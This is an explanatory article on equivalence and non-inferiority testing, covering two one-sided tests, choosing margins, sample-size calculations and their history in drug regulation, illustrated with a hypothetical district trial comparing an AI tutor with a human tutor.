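They offer three possible explanations for the small effects. The research behind the programmes may be unreliable, developers may have turned sound research into poor programmes, or the programmes may work but the trials were too noisy to show it. A school should drop the programme in the first two cases but might want to keep it in the third. The school cannot determine which case it faces from a non-significant result with a wide interval.

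Larger trials would help, but detecting an effect of 0.04 SD with 80% power would require nearly 20,000 pupils, even if their scores were independent. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest measuring outcomes closer to what a programme is meant to change. One EEF trial, for instance, offered pupils money to increase their motivation but used national examination scores as its main outcome.

A trial that is too imprecise to detect a programme's benefit can still be precise enough to pass an equivalence test. The typical interval of −0.09 to +0.21 SD lies inside the invented school district's margin of 0.25 SD, so if a trial comparing an AI tutor with a human one produced that interval, the district would call them equivalent. That margin is wide for school trials, where most programmes change scores by much less.

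Lortie-Forgues and Inglis did not count how many trials had their results misinterpreted in their own reports. Official wording has sometimes made results easy to misread. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, has used the rating "no discernible effects", which means that reviewers could not detect an effect, but a head teacher could easily take it to mean "no effects". The EEF converts results into months of additional progress, and its more recent reports often add the range of impacts consistent with the data. A reader who sees that a programme's impact could be anywhere from one month lost to three months gained is unlikely to conclude that it does nothing.

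### Why medicine adopted equivalence designs earlier

Makers of generic drugs have to show that a copy acts like the original, not that it works better, so regulators were looking for ways to demonstrate similarity decades before the first trial of an AI tutor.

New treatments raised the same problem wherever an effective treatment already existed. Doctors cannot ethically give a placebo to patients with a serious infection if a known antibiotic would cure them, so researchers compare the new drug with the old one. *Non-Inferiority Trials* (Sengul, Escobar and colleagues, 2024) points out that many new treatments are not expected to work better than the standard one, but are supposed to be safer, cheaper or more convenient. Regulators also required comparisons with existing treatments, as the *Medical Journal of Australia* article *Non-inferiority trials* (2009) explains.

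School trials have mostly used tests for a difference, because a funder that pays for a new reading programme usually wants to know whether it improves on ordinary teaching. Schools can also generally buy a tutoring product without waiting for a regulator to decide that it works as well as the alternative. With AI tutors, education faces the same question as medicine, whether a new option works as well as the existing one, because a school may want an AI tutor as a cheaper replacement for a human tutor rather than as an addition to normal lessons.

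### Reporting rules in medicine

Many medical journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Because reports of trials that aim to show similarity were often inadequate, *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006) adapted the checklist for them, and a revised version followed in 2012. Under these rules, authors should state the margin and explain how they chose it, base the sample size on it, and give a confidence interval for the difference, preferably in a graph that also shows the margin.

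According to Axelsson, the extension also recommends calling a trial inconclusive if its interval includes both zero and a difference beyond the margin. The school district's trial, with 50 students per group and an interval from −8.84 to +6.84, would be inconclusive by this rule.

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* revised the main checklist again, which now has 30 items and a new section on open science. The extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials is still used alongside it, according to *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guide from the European clinical research network ECRIN.

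Authors follow some of these rules much better than others. Sengul and colleagues checked 823 non-inferiority trials, 316 from 2014 and 507 from 2019. In both years, about 95% stated a margin. The share that justified it rose from 37% to 57%, but many authors still did not explain why they considered that loss acceptable. Authors should also analyse the data twice, once with all participants in their assigned groups and once with only those who followed the protocol, because poor adherence can make two treatments look more alike than they are. The share of trials that did both fell from 43% to roughly a third.

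A margin protects readers best if researchers publish it before they know the results. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) found that only 8 of 266 non-inferiority trials completed between 2010 and 2015 gave the margin at registration. Of the 208 later published as non-inferiority trials, 94% stated a margin and 41% justified it. Among 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, still only 9% gave the margin at registration.

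This does not show that researchers often change the margin to get the answer they want. The margins matched in the five trials that gave one both at registration and in print. But an earlier study that Reinaud and colleagues cite compared protocols with publications and found different margins in 9% of cases. Readers cannot check whether a margin changed unless the original is on public record.

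Even authors who state a margin can misread their results. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* (2026) describes a trial that declared the heart drug bisoprolol non-inferior to a placebo. The margin worked out at −1.38 on the outcome measure, but the reported interval ran from −1.67 to +2.49, so the data did not rule out a loss larger than the margin. The interval is oddly lopsided and may contain a typing error. A graph showing both the interval and the margin would have made the problem obvious, but fewer than a quarter of the studies in that review included one.

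Axelsson cites surveys showing that authors fairly often presented inconclusive non-inferiority trials as favourable. This seems especially common when the treatment is described as new and the trial has no non-profit funding. Both conditions would apply to many company trials of AI tutors and therapists.

### Better tests or no verdicts

Researchers broadly agree that this is a mistake but disagree about the remedy. The *PNAS* paper calls for more equivalence testing, and its authors have built a free online calculator for it. According to the University of Oxford, the main advantage of equivalence testing is that a small or noisy study will usually give an inconclusive result instead of a finding of no difference. Lakens teaches the method in a textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, which also asks readers to search a recent article for "p > 0.05" and look at what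 its authors concluded.

Amrhein, Greenland and McShane want researchers to stop sorting results into significant and non-significant. The Scientist reported that more than 800 statisticians and scientists signed their comment in *Nature*. Amrhein and colleagues had argued earlier, in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* (2017), that researchers should replace thresholds with "non-automated informed judgment", whatever statistical method they use.

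That criticism applies to equivalence tests as well. With a margin of 5 points, an AI tutor passes if the confidence interval ends at −4.9 and fails if it ends at −5.1, although the evidence is almost the same. But a school district still has to decide whether to buy the tutor. Setting the margin in advance stops the seller from seeing the results and then claiming that a loss of 7 points is acceptable. Judgement alone doesn't prevent this, which seems a good reason to keep the test and report the interval with it.

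A reader who commented on the Times Higher Education article thought the argument was too "puritan". The reader said that exact phrasing matters little if authors report their numbers clearly, because scientists should be able to interpret them. Jakub Tomek, one of the *PNAS* authors, replied that many people read quickly and that later papers repeat the claim of "no difference" without the data behind it. The press coverage of ChatGPT's hints supports Tomek's point, since it left out most of the study's complications.

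## How do two one-sided tests show equivalence?

An equivalence test begins with the assumption that the two tutors differ by at least the margin. Researchers conclude that the tutors match only if the data contradict this assumption. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST).

### The hypotheses and the tests

Let D again be the true difference, AI minus human, and let δ be the margin. The hypotheses are:

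- Null hypothesis: D ≤ −δ or D ≥ +δ
- Alternative hypothesis: −δ < D < +δ

In the school district's trial, the null hypothesis is that students with the AI tutor average at least 5 points lower or at least 5 points higher than the others. TOST splits it into those two parts and tests each one. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

t_lower = (d + δ) / SE and t_upper = (d − δ) / SE.

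Researchers calculate how many standard errors the observed difference lies from the lower end of the margin (t_lower) and from the upper end (t_upper). In a large trial at the 5% level, they reject "at least 5 points lower" if t_lower is above 1.645, and "at least 5 points higher" if t_upper is below −1.645. In a small trial the cutoffs are slightly stricter, because the standard error is a less precise estimate.

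With 50 students per group, the observed difference is −1 and the standard error is 4. This gives t_lower = 1.0 and t_upper = −1.5, with p-values of 0.16 and 0.07. The district can reject neither part of the null hypothesis, so the trial does not show equivalence. With 400 students per group and the same observed difference, the standard error is 1.41, which gives t_lower = 2.83 and t_upper = −4.24. The p-values are 0.002 and 0.00001, so the trial shows equivalence.

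The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two, because both tests must succeed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) defines it this way. The larger p-value always comes from the test against the end of the margin closer to the observed difference. The district would therefore report 0.16 for the small trial and 0.002 for the larger one.

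Schuirmann warns that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. The trial with 50 students per group gives the district no reason to think that the tutors differ by 5 points or more, and a larger trial of the same tutors might well show that they are equivalent.

### Why two tests need no correction

Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter. A company that compared its tutor with an identical one on 20 unrelated outcomes would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant advantage to advertise. TOST does not have this problem, because both of its tests must succeed before researchers can declare equivalence.

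*Multiple testing* (2026) adds that at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, because they are at opposite ends of the same scale. Suppose students with the AI tutor truly score 5 points lower. The hypothesis "at least 5 points lower" is then true, and the test will wrongly reject it in 5% of trials. The hypothesis "at least 5 points higher" is false, so rejecting it is not an error. The district would wrongly declare equivalence only if it rejected both, which cannot happen in more than 5% of trials.

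Li, Sinks and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* that this holds for any number of tests, as long as researchers make their claim only when every test succeeds. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test.

### Why the interval is 90%

Researchers can get the same verdict from a confidence interval. The condition t_lower > 1.645 means that d + δ is more than 1.645 standard errors, which is the same as

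d − 1.645 × SE > −δ.

The left side is the lower limit of the 90% confidence interval. The other test gives the matching condition for the upper limit, so a trial passes TOST at the 5% level exactly when its whole 90% interval lies between −δ and +δ. With 50 students per group, the interval runs from −7.6 to +5.6, which extends past both ends of the margin. With 400 per group, it runs from −3.3 to +1.3, which is well inside the margin.

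The usual test for a difference corresponds to a 95% interval instead, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out in a review of statistical practice. Using a 90% interval still limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. The interval misses the true difference in 10% of trials, but it lies entirely above it in 5% and entirely below it in the other 5%. If students with the AI tutor truly score 5 points lower, only an interval that lies too high can make the tutors look equivalent, because one that lies too low falls outside the margin.

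The argument works only because the interval leaves out 5% on each side. Li and colleagues show that a 90% interval with unequal tails does not limit the risk of falsely concluding equivalence to 5%. If it left out 8% on one side and 2% on the other, that risk could reach 8%.

A 95% interval limits the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence to 2.5%, the level in the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline. The district's trial with 400 students per group would also pass using this interval. Knopov and Shvai recommend that researchers always report the interval along with the margin. A reader who thinks a 5-point margin is too generous can then check whether the trial would also have passed with a 3-point margin.

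### Four combinations of results

A test for a difference and a test for equivalence check different things, so a trial can pass both, only one or neither. The table also includes a trial with 400 students per group and a 6-point gap.

| Students per group | Observed difference | 90% interval | p-value for zero difference | TOST p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1 | −7.6 to +5.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | No significant difference, not shown to be equivalent |
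| 400 | −1 | −3.3 to +1.3 | 0.48 | 0.002 | No significant difference, equivalent |
| 5,000 | −1 | −1.7 to −0.3 | 0.012 | below 0.001 | Significant difference, equivalent |
| 400 | −6 | −8.3 to −3.7 | below 0.001 | 0.76 | Significant difference, not shown to be equivalent |

The trials with 50 and 400 students per group both found a 1-point gap that was not significant, but TOST shows equivalence only in the larger one. With 5,000 students per group, the district can conclude that the human tutor is better, but by less than the difference it had decided to ignore.

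The 6-point gap shows that the human tutor is better, but not that the advantage is at least 5 points, because the 90% interval includes gaps of about 4 points. To show an advantage that large, the district would need a minimum-effect test, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes as the opposite of an equivalence test. The whole interval would have to lie beyond the 5-point margin, which would take an observed gap of at least 7.3 points with 400 students per group.

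The same review gives the example of a learning app trial with 100 pupils and a margin of 0.2 SD. The interval extends well past the margin, so the trial shows neither that the app's effect is negligible nor that it is large enough to matter.

### Non-inferiority uses one of the tests

To show that the AI tutor is non-inferior, the district has to reject only the hypothesis that its students score at least 5 points lower. It would drop the other test and check only the lower limit of the confidence interval. The trial with 50 students per group still fails, with a p-value of 0.16, and the one with 400 that found a 1-point gap still passes.

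Non-inferiority testing and TOST can disagree when the AI tutor does better. If its students had scored 6 points higher in a trial with 400 students per group, the interval would run from +3.7 to +8.3. The AI tutor would be non-inferior and significantly better, but TOST would not show equivalence because the interval includes advantages of 5 points or more.

### How many students the test needs

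The interval rule also gives the required sample size. Suppose the tutors are truly equal and the district wants an 80% chance of showing equivalence at the 5% level.

1. The trial passes if the observed difference is less than δ − 1.645 × SE away from zero, in either direction.
2. When the true difference is zero, 80% of observed differences fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero, with 10% beyond that on each side.
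3. The distance in step 1 must therefore equal 1.282 × SE, which gives δ = 2.927 × SE.
4. Replacing SE with SD × √(2/n) and solving for the number of students per group gives

n = 2 × 2.927² × (SD/δ)² ≈ 17.1 × (SD/δ)².

For the district's margin of 0.25 SD, this is about 274 students per group. For a margin of 0.10 SD, it is 1,713, because dividing the margin by 2.5 multiplies the required number of students by 6.25.

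The trial also has a minimum size. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside the margin if that distance exceeds 5 points. With fewer than about 87 students per group, the district's trial would fail even if both groups had the same average score. For a margin of 0.10 SD, the minimum is 542 per group. A non-inferiority trial has no minimum, because a large enough advantage for the AI tutor can make up for a wide interval. With 50 students per group, a non-inferiority trial would pass if students with the AI tutor scored at least 1.6 points higher.

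The next table gives the probability that the district's trial shows equivalence, if the standard deviation is known to be 20 points.

| Students per group | Tutors truly equal | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 150 | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| 274 | 80% | 73% | 5% |
| 400 | 94% | 88% | 5% |

In the last column, every pass is a mistake. Adding students makes a correct finding of equivalence much more likely, while the risk of a false one stays at or below 5%. A company that has to pass an equivalence test therefore has a reason to pay for a large trial.

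Researchers who plan for a true difference of zero may recruit too few students. For 80% power, the district needs about 325 students per group if the human tutor is truly 1 point better, and about 550 if the human tutor is 2 points better. If the tutors are equally effective but the standard deviation is 25 points instead of 20, the required number rises from 274 per group to 428. The formula also assumes that students' scores are independent, so a trial in which many students share a teacher or a school has to be larger.

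If the tutors were equal, the district would need 198 students per group to show non-inferiority. That is fewer than for equivalence because only a result that is too low can make the trial fail. At the stricter 2.5% level, the number rises to 252, the same as a conventional test needs for 80% power to detect a 5-point gap.

Knopov and Shvai describe a study that compared two ways of training an image model, with only two training runs for each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but TOST gave a p-value of 0.33, so the study did not show equivalence. They estimate that a study with so few runs had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that it would have needed about 12 runs per method for 80% power even if the methods were identical.

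Their figure of 12 is very uncertain because they estimated the variation between runs from the same four runs. A 95% interval for the required number is 4 to 3,542. They suggest that researchers who estimate variation from a small pilot study use the upper end of its plausible range, so that the main study is less likely to be too small.

### Origins in drug testing

Generic drugs gave statisticians a practical reason to work on the problem. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) wrote in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem* that developing a drug equivalent to an established one typically costs 1% or less of what it costs to develop a new drug. The maker of the copy has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the copy matches the original in how much of the active ingredient reaches the blood and how fast. Researchers usually measure the ingredient's peak concentration and total exposure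 over time.

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) traces testing against a fixed margin to a 1959 textbook by Erich Lehmann. In the 1970s, Wilfred Westlake proposed judging bioequivalence by a confidence interval. Schuirmann described the two one-sided tests in 1981. In 1987 he compared them with the older power approach and noted that they lead to the same conclusion as an ordinary 90% confidence interval, which Westlake had also recommended.

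Westlake also proposed a confidence interval that was always centred on "no difference", but the proposal did not last. Helmut (2015), in *Forget Westlake’s symmetrical CI*, a post on a bioequivalence forum, explains that Westlake thought physicians were uncomfortable with intervals centred elsewhere. For the district's trial with 400 students per group, the 90% version would run from −2.8 to +2.8, which hides that students with the AI tutor scored lower. Helmut calls the interval an "information sink" and writes that no regulator would accept it.

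Regulators had reason to prefer TOST to the power approach, under which a more precise study could fail where a less precise one passed. In Schuirmann's example of such a pair, the more precise study passes TOST and the less precise one fails. As the standard error shrinks, observed differences further from zero can pass TOST, because a true difference beyond the margin becomes easier to rule out. Brown and colleagues note that guidelines in both the United States and Europe recommended TOST by the early 1990s.

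The usual rule is that the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits treat the drugs alike even though they are not equally far from 100%, because if a copy delivers 80% as much of the ingredient as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the copy. Li and colleagues explain that researchers analyse the logarithms of the measurements, which turns the ratio into a difference. The logarithms of 0.8 and 1.25 are −0.223 and +0.223, so the margin is symmetric on that scale and the ordinary procedure applies.

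The limits apply to the whole confidence interval, so the rule does not allow a generic drug to deliver 20% less than the original, as people sometimes assume. A copy with an estimated ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.78 to 0.93 would fail because the interval extends below 0.80, even though the estimate is within the limits. Similarly, a school trial would not meet this standard if it reported only that its observed difference was smaller than the margin.

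### Does TOST demand too much of noisy trials?

With 100 students per group, the district would wrongly declare equivalence in only 2% of trials if the true gap were 5 points, although the procedure allows 5%. It would have only a 10% chance of declaring equivalence if the two tutors were identical. Some statisticians think a modified TOST could declare equivalence in more trials without exceeding the 5% limit.

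*Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) gives a formula for the error rate at the edge of the margin:

α − Φ(1.645 − 2δ/SE),

where α is 5% and Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The second term is close to zero in a precise trial but grows as the trial becomes noisier. It comes from trials in which two mistakes cancel out. Suppose the AI tutor truly lowers scores by 5 points but, by chance, its students do very well. The district might wrongly reject "at least 5 points lower" and then fail to reject "at least 5 points higher", so it would not declare equivalence. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) describes this as reaching the correct conclusion by the wrong reasoning.

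Li and colleagues state that the error rate of TOST is exactly 5%, while Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, state that it is lower. Both are right because they report different rates. Li and colleagues give the highest error rate across all possible noise levels, which a trial approaches as it becomes very precise, while Boulaguiem and colleagues give the rate at a particular study's noise level.

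Brown and colleagues object that TOST is statistically biased, meaning that at the 5% level its chance of declaring equivalence can fall below 5% even when two interventions really are equivalent. With 50 students per group, that chance is zero. Declaring equivalence at random 5% of the time, without looking at the scores, would have the same maximum error rate and more power.

Brown and colleagues constructed an unbiased test that shows equivalence in every study where TOST does, and in some noisier studies where TOST doesn't. In one of their calculations, the standard error was 0.55 times the margin, and the new test was almost twice as likely as TOST to show that identical treatments were equivalent. The district's trial would have a standard error that large with about 106 students per group. But the improvement was negligible when TOST already had more than 80% power, or when the standard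 error was below 0.4 times the margin, as it would be in the district's trial with 200 students per group.

*re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021) describes a simpler alternative, an "optimal" test based on the size of the observed difference regardless of its direction. A trial passes if the difference is smaller than a cutoff, which researchers set so that exactly 5% of trials would pass if the true gap equalled the margin. If the standard deviation is known to be 20, the cutoff is about 0.55 points for a small trial with 50 students per group. The trial would then pass 11% of the time if the tutors were equal.

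That is more power than TOST has, but a pass would be weak evidence of equivalence, because it would be only about twice as likely if the tutors were equal as if they were 5 points apart. A trial with an observed difference of 0.5 points would pass even though its 90% interval ran from −6.1 to +7.1.

Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, ridicule this kind of result in a fable. An emperor's statistician presents a new test that declares equivalence when the estimated effect is zero, even though its standard error is 100,000 times the margin. The emperor replies that nobody could distinguish between the hypotheses with such data, and dismisses him. Perlman and Wu argue that the new tests get their extra power by accepting studies that contain almost no information. When a study is noisy, they say, "more observations are needed" rather than a new test.

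Under the optimal test, a less precise trial can have an easier standard to meet, which is the same flaw that Schuirmann found in the power approach. With 10 students per group instead of 50, the cutoff would be 0.66 points instead of 0.55, so an observed difference of 0.6 points would pass in the smaller trial and fail in the larger one. Schuirmann, whom Perlman and Wu quote, thought it unacceptable that a study could pass a test however large its standard error was.

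Brown and colleagues looked for a fundamental argument against such tests and could not find one. They point out that any test that never passes studies above some level of noise will lose all its power when the noise is great enough. But they acknowledged that their test could leave a statistician in the "embarrassing position" of declaring equivalence when the estimated difference was outside the margin, so they offered two modified versions. One never passes a study whose estimate is outside the margin, and the other never passes a study above a certain level of noise.

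For a district choosing a tutor, Perlman and Wu have the better argument. A trial with 50 students per group cannot reliably distinguish equal tutors from tutors 5 points apart, and a test that does not find equivalence reflects that limit. The dispute also matters little for well-planned trials. *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses* accepts that TOST is biased in finite samples but shows that, for a fixed margin, no test at the same significance level has greater power as the sample becomes very large.

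### Recent corrections and alternatives

Boulaguiem and colleagues' α-TOST keeps the two tests but relaxes the significance level until the actual error rate at the edge of the margin is 5%. In the district's trial with 100 students per group, the level would rise from 5% to about 7%, so the interval would be 86% instead of 90%. The chance of recognising equal tutors as equivalent would rise from 10% to 23%. If the standard deviation is known, this adjustment gives the same rule as the "optimal" test, so Perlman and Wu's criticism also applies in very noisy trials.

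The correction may be more useful when researchers must show equivalence on several outcomes, as makers of generic drugs do for peak concentration and total exposure. Every interval has to lie inside its margin, which keeps the risk of falsely concluding equivalence low but makes true equivalence harder to show. If a district trial had 80% power for each of three school subjects with unrelated results, it would have only a 51% chance of showing equivalence in all three. Boulaguiem and colleagues extended α-TOST to multiple outcomes, accounting for how closely they are related, and in their simulations it had higher power than ordinary TOST.

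Other statisticians object to using a test to make the decision. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, so researchers should weigh the losses that each possible mistake would cause. For a simple trial, Lindley found that this gave a seriously different result from the usual significance tests. In such an analysis, the district would have to weigh the money saved by using the AI tutor against the harm to students if it taught them less. TOST includes these only indirectly, through the margin and the error level.

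Koobs and Koning also propose that researchers replace the pass-or-fail verdict with the smallest margin that the data support at a chosen error level. With the two one-sided tests at 5%, the district's trials that found a 1-point gap would support margins of 7.6 points with 50 students per group, 3.3 points with 400 and 1.7 points with 5,000. Readers could then see how large a difference each trial ruled out.

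Critics have called such a figure exploratory, because the margin is chosen to be just large enough for the test to reject it. Koobs and Koning reply that if researchers fix the error level at 5% in advance, the true difference is still guaranteed to be smaller than the reported margin in at least 95% of trials. They think this guarantee is more useful to someone making a decision than the result of a test at a margin that may be hard to defend.

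The guarantee fails if researchers look at the results for many error levels and then pick the one they like. Koobs and Koning address this with e-values, measures of evidence that average no more than 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. An e-value of 20 or more therefore occurs at most 5% of the time when that hypothesis is true. They developed an e-value version of TOST and a curve of margins. Readers can choose a margin from the curve after seeing the data, under a weaker guarantee that holds on average. Researchers can also combine independent trials by multiplying their e-values, so two trials that each gave an e-value of 5 against a 5-point gap would together give 25.

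## How is the equivalence margin chosen, and what does it decide?

The margin determines what researchers are claiming when they call two tutors equivalent. In the district's trial with 400 students per group, students with the AI tutor scored 1 point lower, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.3 to +1.3. These results show equivalence with a margin of 5 points (p = 0.002) but not with a margin of 3 points (p = 0.08).

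A reader who doesn't know the margin learns little from the words "statistically equivalent". A company could claim statistical equivalence after passing a test with a margin of 15 points. A loss that large would move an average student down to about the 23rd percentile.

### The smallest margin a trial can pass

A reader who doubts the margin can work out the smallest one that the trial would have passed. It is whichever limit of the 90% interval lies further from zero, without its sign:

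smallest passing margin = |d| + 1.645 × SE.

For the district's trial with 400 students per group, this is 3.3 points. Koobs and Koning want researchers to report this figure, and readers can calculate it themselves for any study that gives an interval or a standard error. Non-inferiority depends only on the lower limit of the interval, so if that limit is above zero, the trial passes with any margin.

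The figure combines the size of the gap with the uncertainty about it. A gap of about 2.7 points in a trial with 5,000 students per group would also give a figure of 3.3 points, so readers also need the estimate itself. They still have to decide whether a difference of 3.3 points matters.

### Which differences matter?

The most direct approach is to set the margin at the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would change the decision. Axelsson suggests asking how much better the established intervention would have to be for someone to reject the new one.

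The acceptable margin depends on what students would get without the AI tutor. Suppose a human tutor raises scores by 8 points compared with no tutoring, and a district can afford human tutors for only a fifth of its students. The district's average score then rises by 1.6 points. If the district could afford an AI tutor for everyone, the average would rise by 3 points even if the AI tutor were 5 points worse than a human one. This district could reasonably accept a margin of 5 points. A neighbouring district that already gives every student a human tutor would lose 5 points per student by switching, so it should want a much smaller margin.

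Axelsson also suggests asking how large a loss would be acceptable given the new intervention's advantages. But the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline for medicines says that researchers should not argue for a wider margin because they expect a new treatment to be safer or more convenient. It says they should demonstrate the advantage in the trial, and regulators can then weigh it against any loss of efficacy.

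A trial in rural Pakistan shows why it is risky to base a margin on expected advantages. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of delivering the same programme to women with depression during and after pregnancy. Community health workers led the sessions in the established version. In the new version, a tablet app with animated characters delivered most of the therapy's content, and local women with no health training provided support. The new version cost more in the trial, at $69 per woman compared with $59, even without the $147,793 spent on designing the app. Rahman and colleagues estimate that at full capacity the new version would cost $24 per woman and the established one $44. That estimate may be right, but a margin widened to reflect those savings would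 have rested on a forecast rather than on the costs measured in the trial.

The agency's objection is weaker for an AI tutor with a known price. Even then, a district might have to pay staff to supervise the students, which would reduce the savings.

### Asking patients and experts

Medical researchers often start from the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients or clinicians consider worthwhile. According to Axelsson, researchers can estimate it by asking people directly or by comparing a new measure with an older one whose minimal important difference they already know. He cites a 2008 review that put the difference at roughly 0.25 to 0.50 SD for questionnaires that patients fill in.

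The European Medicines Agency expects a margin to be smaller than the minimal important difference, which makes sense because a difference of that size matters by definition. Not every trial follows this advice. Mohammad Azmi, Abdul Jalal and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, planned to test whether counselling from ChatGPT prepares patients for a colonoscopy as well as standard counselling does. Doctors score bowel cleanliness from 0 to 9. The team assumed a minimal important difference of 1.1 points and set the margin at 1.1 points too.

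The margin of 1.1 points was based on studies in which differences of one point or less did not materially affect the detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Those findings support a margin of at most 1 point. Under the trial's sample-size method, using 1.1 instead of 1 also reduces the number of patients required per group from about 52 to 43.

A minimal important difference often describes a change in one person, whereas a margin describes a gap between two averages. As Axelsson points out, a change that is trivial for one person can matter as an average, and the reverse can also be true. An average loss of 1.1 points on the bowel scale could mean that everyone is slightly less well prepared, or that one patient in five loses 5 or 6 points and has to repeat the procedure.

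Liou, Bradt and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Music Therapy Versus Cognitive Behavioral Therapy via Telehealth for Anxiety*, a study of 300 cancer survivors. No one had established how large a difference between groups on their anxiety scale would be important, so they started from the change considered important for an individual, 1.7 points, and planned for a smaller margin of 1.47. Patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard treatment, improved by 2.97 points by the end of treatment. The planned margin was about half of that improvement, some of which would probably have occurred without treatment.

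Music therapy did slightly better, and the 95% interval ruled out a disadvantage of more than 0.49 points, so it would have passed even with a much stricter margin.

Researchers can also ask experts to agree on a margin. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, four clinicians agreed on a margin of 10 percentage points in the share of women who recovered. They considered the programme's effect in an earlier trial, other trials of depression treatments, and the share of patients who recover without treatment (a quarter to a third within three to six months).

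All four had helped to design the trial. People in that position have an incentive to choose a wide margin, because it lets them recruit fewer participants and makes success more likely. A company's staff would have the same incentive if they set the margin for its AI tutor. Teachers and parents with no stake in the result would be a better choice.

### The regulators' two steps

For medicines, regulators also limit the margin based on the comparator's known effect. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline, meant to replace its 2005 guideline on choosing margins, describes the method in detail. Consultation on the draft closed in May 2026.

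1. Researchers pool earlier randomised trials to estimate how much better the comparator is than a placebo. They use the lower limit of the 95% interval instead of the estimate itself, in case the true effect is smaller than it appeared.
2. They allow the new treatment to lose only a fraction of that amount.

In the agency's example, the interval for the comparator's benefit runs from 10 to 16 units. A margin of 4 would preserve at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, of the benefit. Axelsson describes a widespread rule that the margin should be no more than half the lower limit, or 5 units here.

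Suppose the district estimates that a human tutor raises scores by 8 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 10. The half rule then gives a margin of 3 points, half of the interval's lower end, and the trial with 400 students per group fails to show equivalence. The table compares several margins, and its last column gives the number of students per group needed for 80% power if the tutors are equally effective.

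| Margin in points | In SD units | Share of a 6-point effect kept | Result with 400 per group | Students needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 17% | Equivalent | 274 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 33% | Equivalent | 429 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 50% | Not shown to be equivalent | 762 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 83% | Not shown to be equivalent | 6,852 |

If the human tutor's true effect is 6 points, an AI tutor could be within the 5-point margin and still raise scores by only a little over 1 point compared with no tutoring. The margin looks large relative to the human tutor's effect, even though it may look modest on a 100-point test.

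The last column shows why researchers are tempted to choose wide margins. The European Medicines Agency says that if a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant loss, researchers should admit this rather than choose an arbitrary margin they can achieve.

#### The perinatal depression trial

The same check applies to Rahman and colleagues' margin. The original trial of the programme included more than 900 women. Of those who received the programme, 77% recovered, compared with 47% of those who received enhanced usual care. The estimated benefit was 30 percentage points, so a margin of 10 points would preserve two thirds of it.

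The conservative first step uses the lower limit of the original trial's 95% interval. If the trial had 450 women in each group and their recoveries were independent, that interval would run from about 24 to 36 points. A margin of 10 points would preserve 58% of the lower limit, which satisfies the half rule. This reconstruction is rough, and the real interval was probably wider because the trial assigned whole communities, not individual women, to each group. But the margin would satisfy the rule as long as the lower limit was at least 20 points and the programme still worked as well as it had before.

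In the trial, 92.3% of women with the app-assisted version had recovered three months after birth, compared with 83.5% with the established one. The lower limit of the interval for the difference was +4.25 points, so the app-assisted version would have passed with any margin. At six months, the difference was 2.9 points, with an interval from −1.3 to +7.1, so it would have passed with any margin above 1.3 points.

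#### What the two steps leave out

The European Medicines Agency says that a margin calculated from past trials can be enough if a company only needs to show that its drug is better than a placebo, in a trial that has no placebo group for ethical reasons. If the company wants to claim that its drug is about as good as the treatment it is compared with, it also has to explain why a loss of effectiveness as large as the margin would be clinically acceptable.

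Preserving a set percentage of a treatment's effect doesn't show that the remaining loss is acceptable. If a treatment saves 20 lives per 100 patients, one that preserves half of its effect saves 10 fewer. Rahman and colleagues' margin allowed up to 10 more women in every 100 to remain depressed, and the success of the original programme doesn't establish whether that is acceptable. Claims that an AI tutor matches a human one are about relative performance, so they need to justify both the share of the human tutor's effect that must be preserved and the size of the loss that is allowed.

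The agency also describes an alternative called the synthesis approach. Researchers combine the old and new trials into a single estimate and test directly whether the new treatment preserves a chosen share of the comparator's effect. For the district, the requirement of preserving half would mean testing whether

d + 0.5 × C > 0,

where d is the difference between the tutors and C is the human tutor's effect over no tutoring. With d at −1 and C at 8, the left side is 3 points. Its standard error is about 1.50, so the 95% interval starts at 0.05 and the AI tutor narrowly passes. It fails with the fixed margin of 3 points because that method takes the pessimistic end of the interval twice, once for the old trials and once for the new one.

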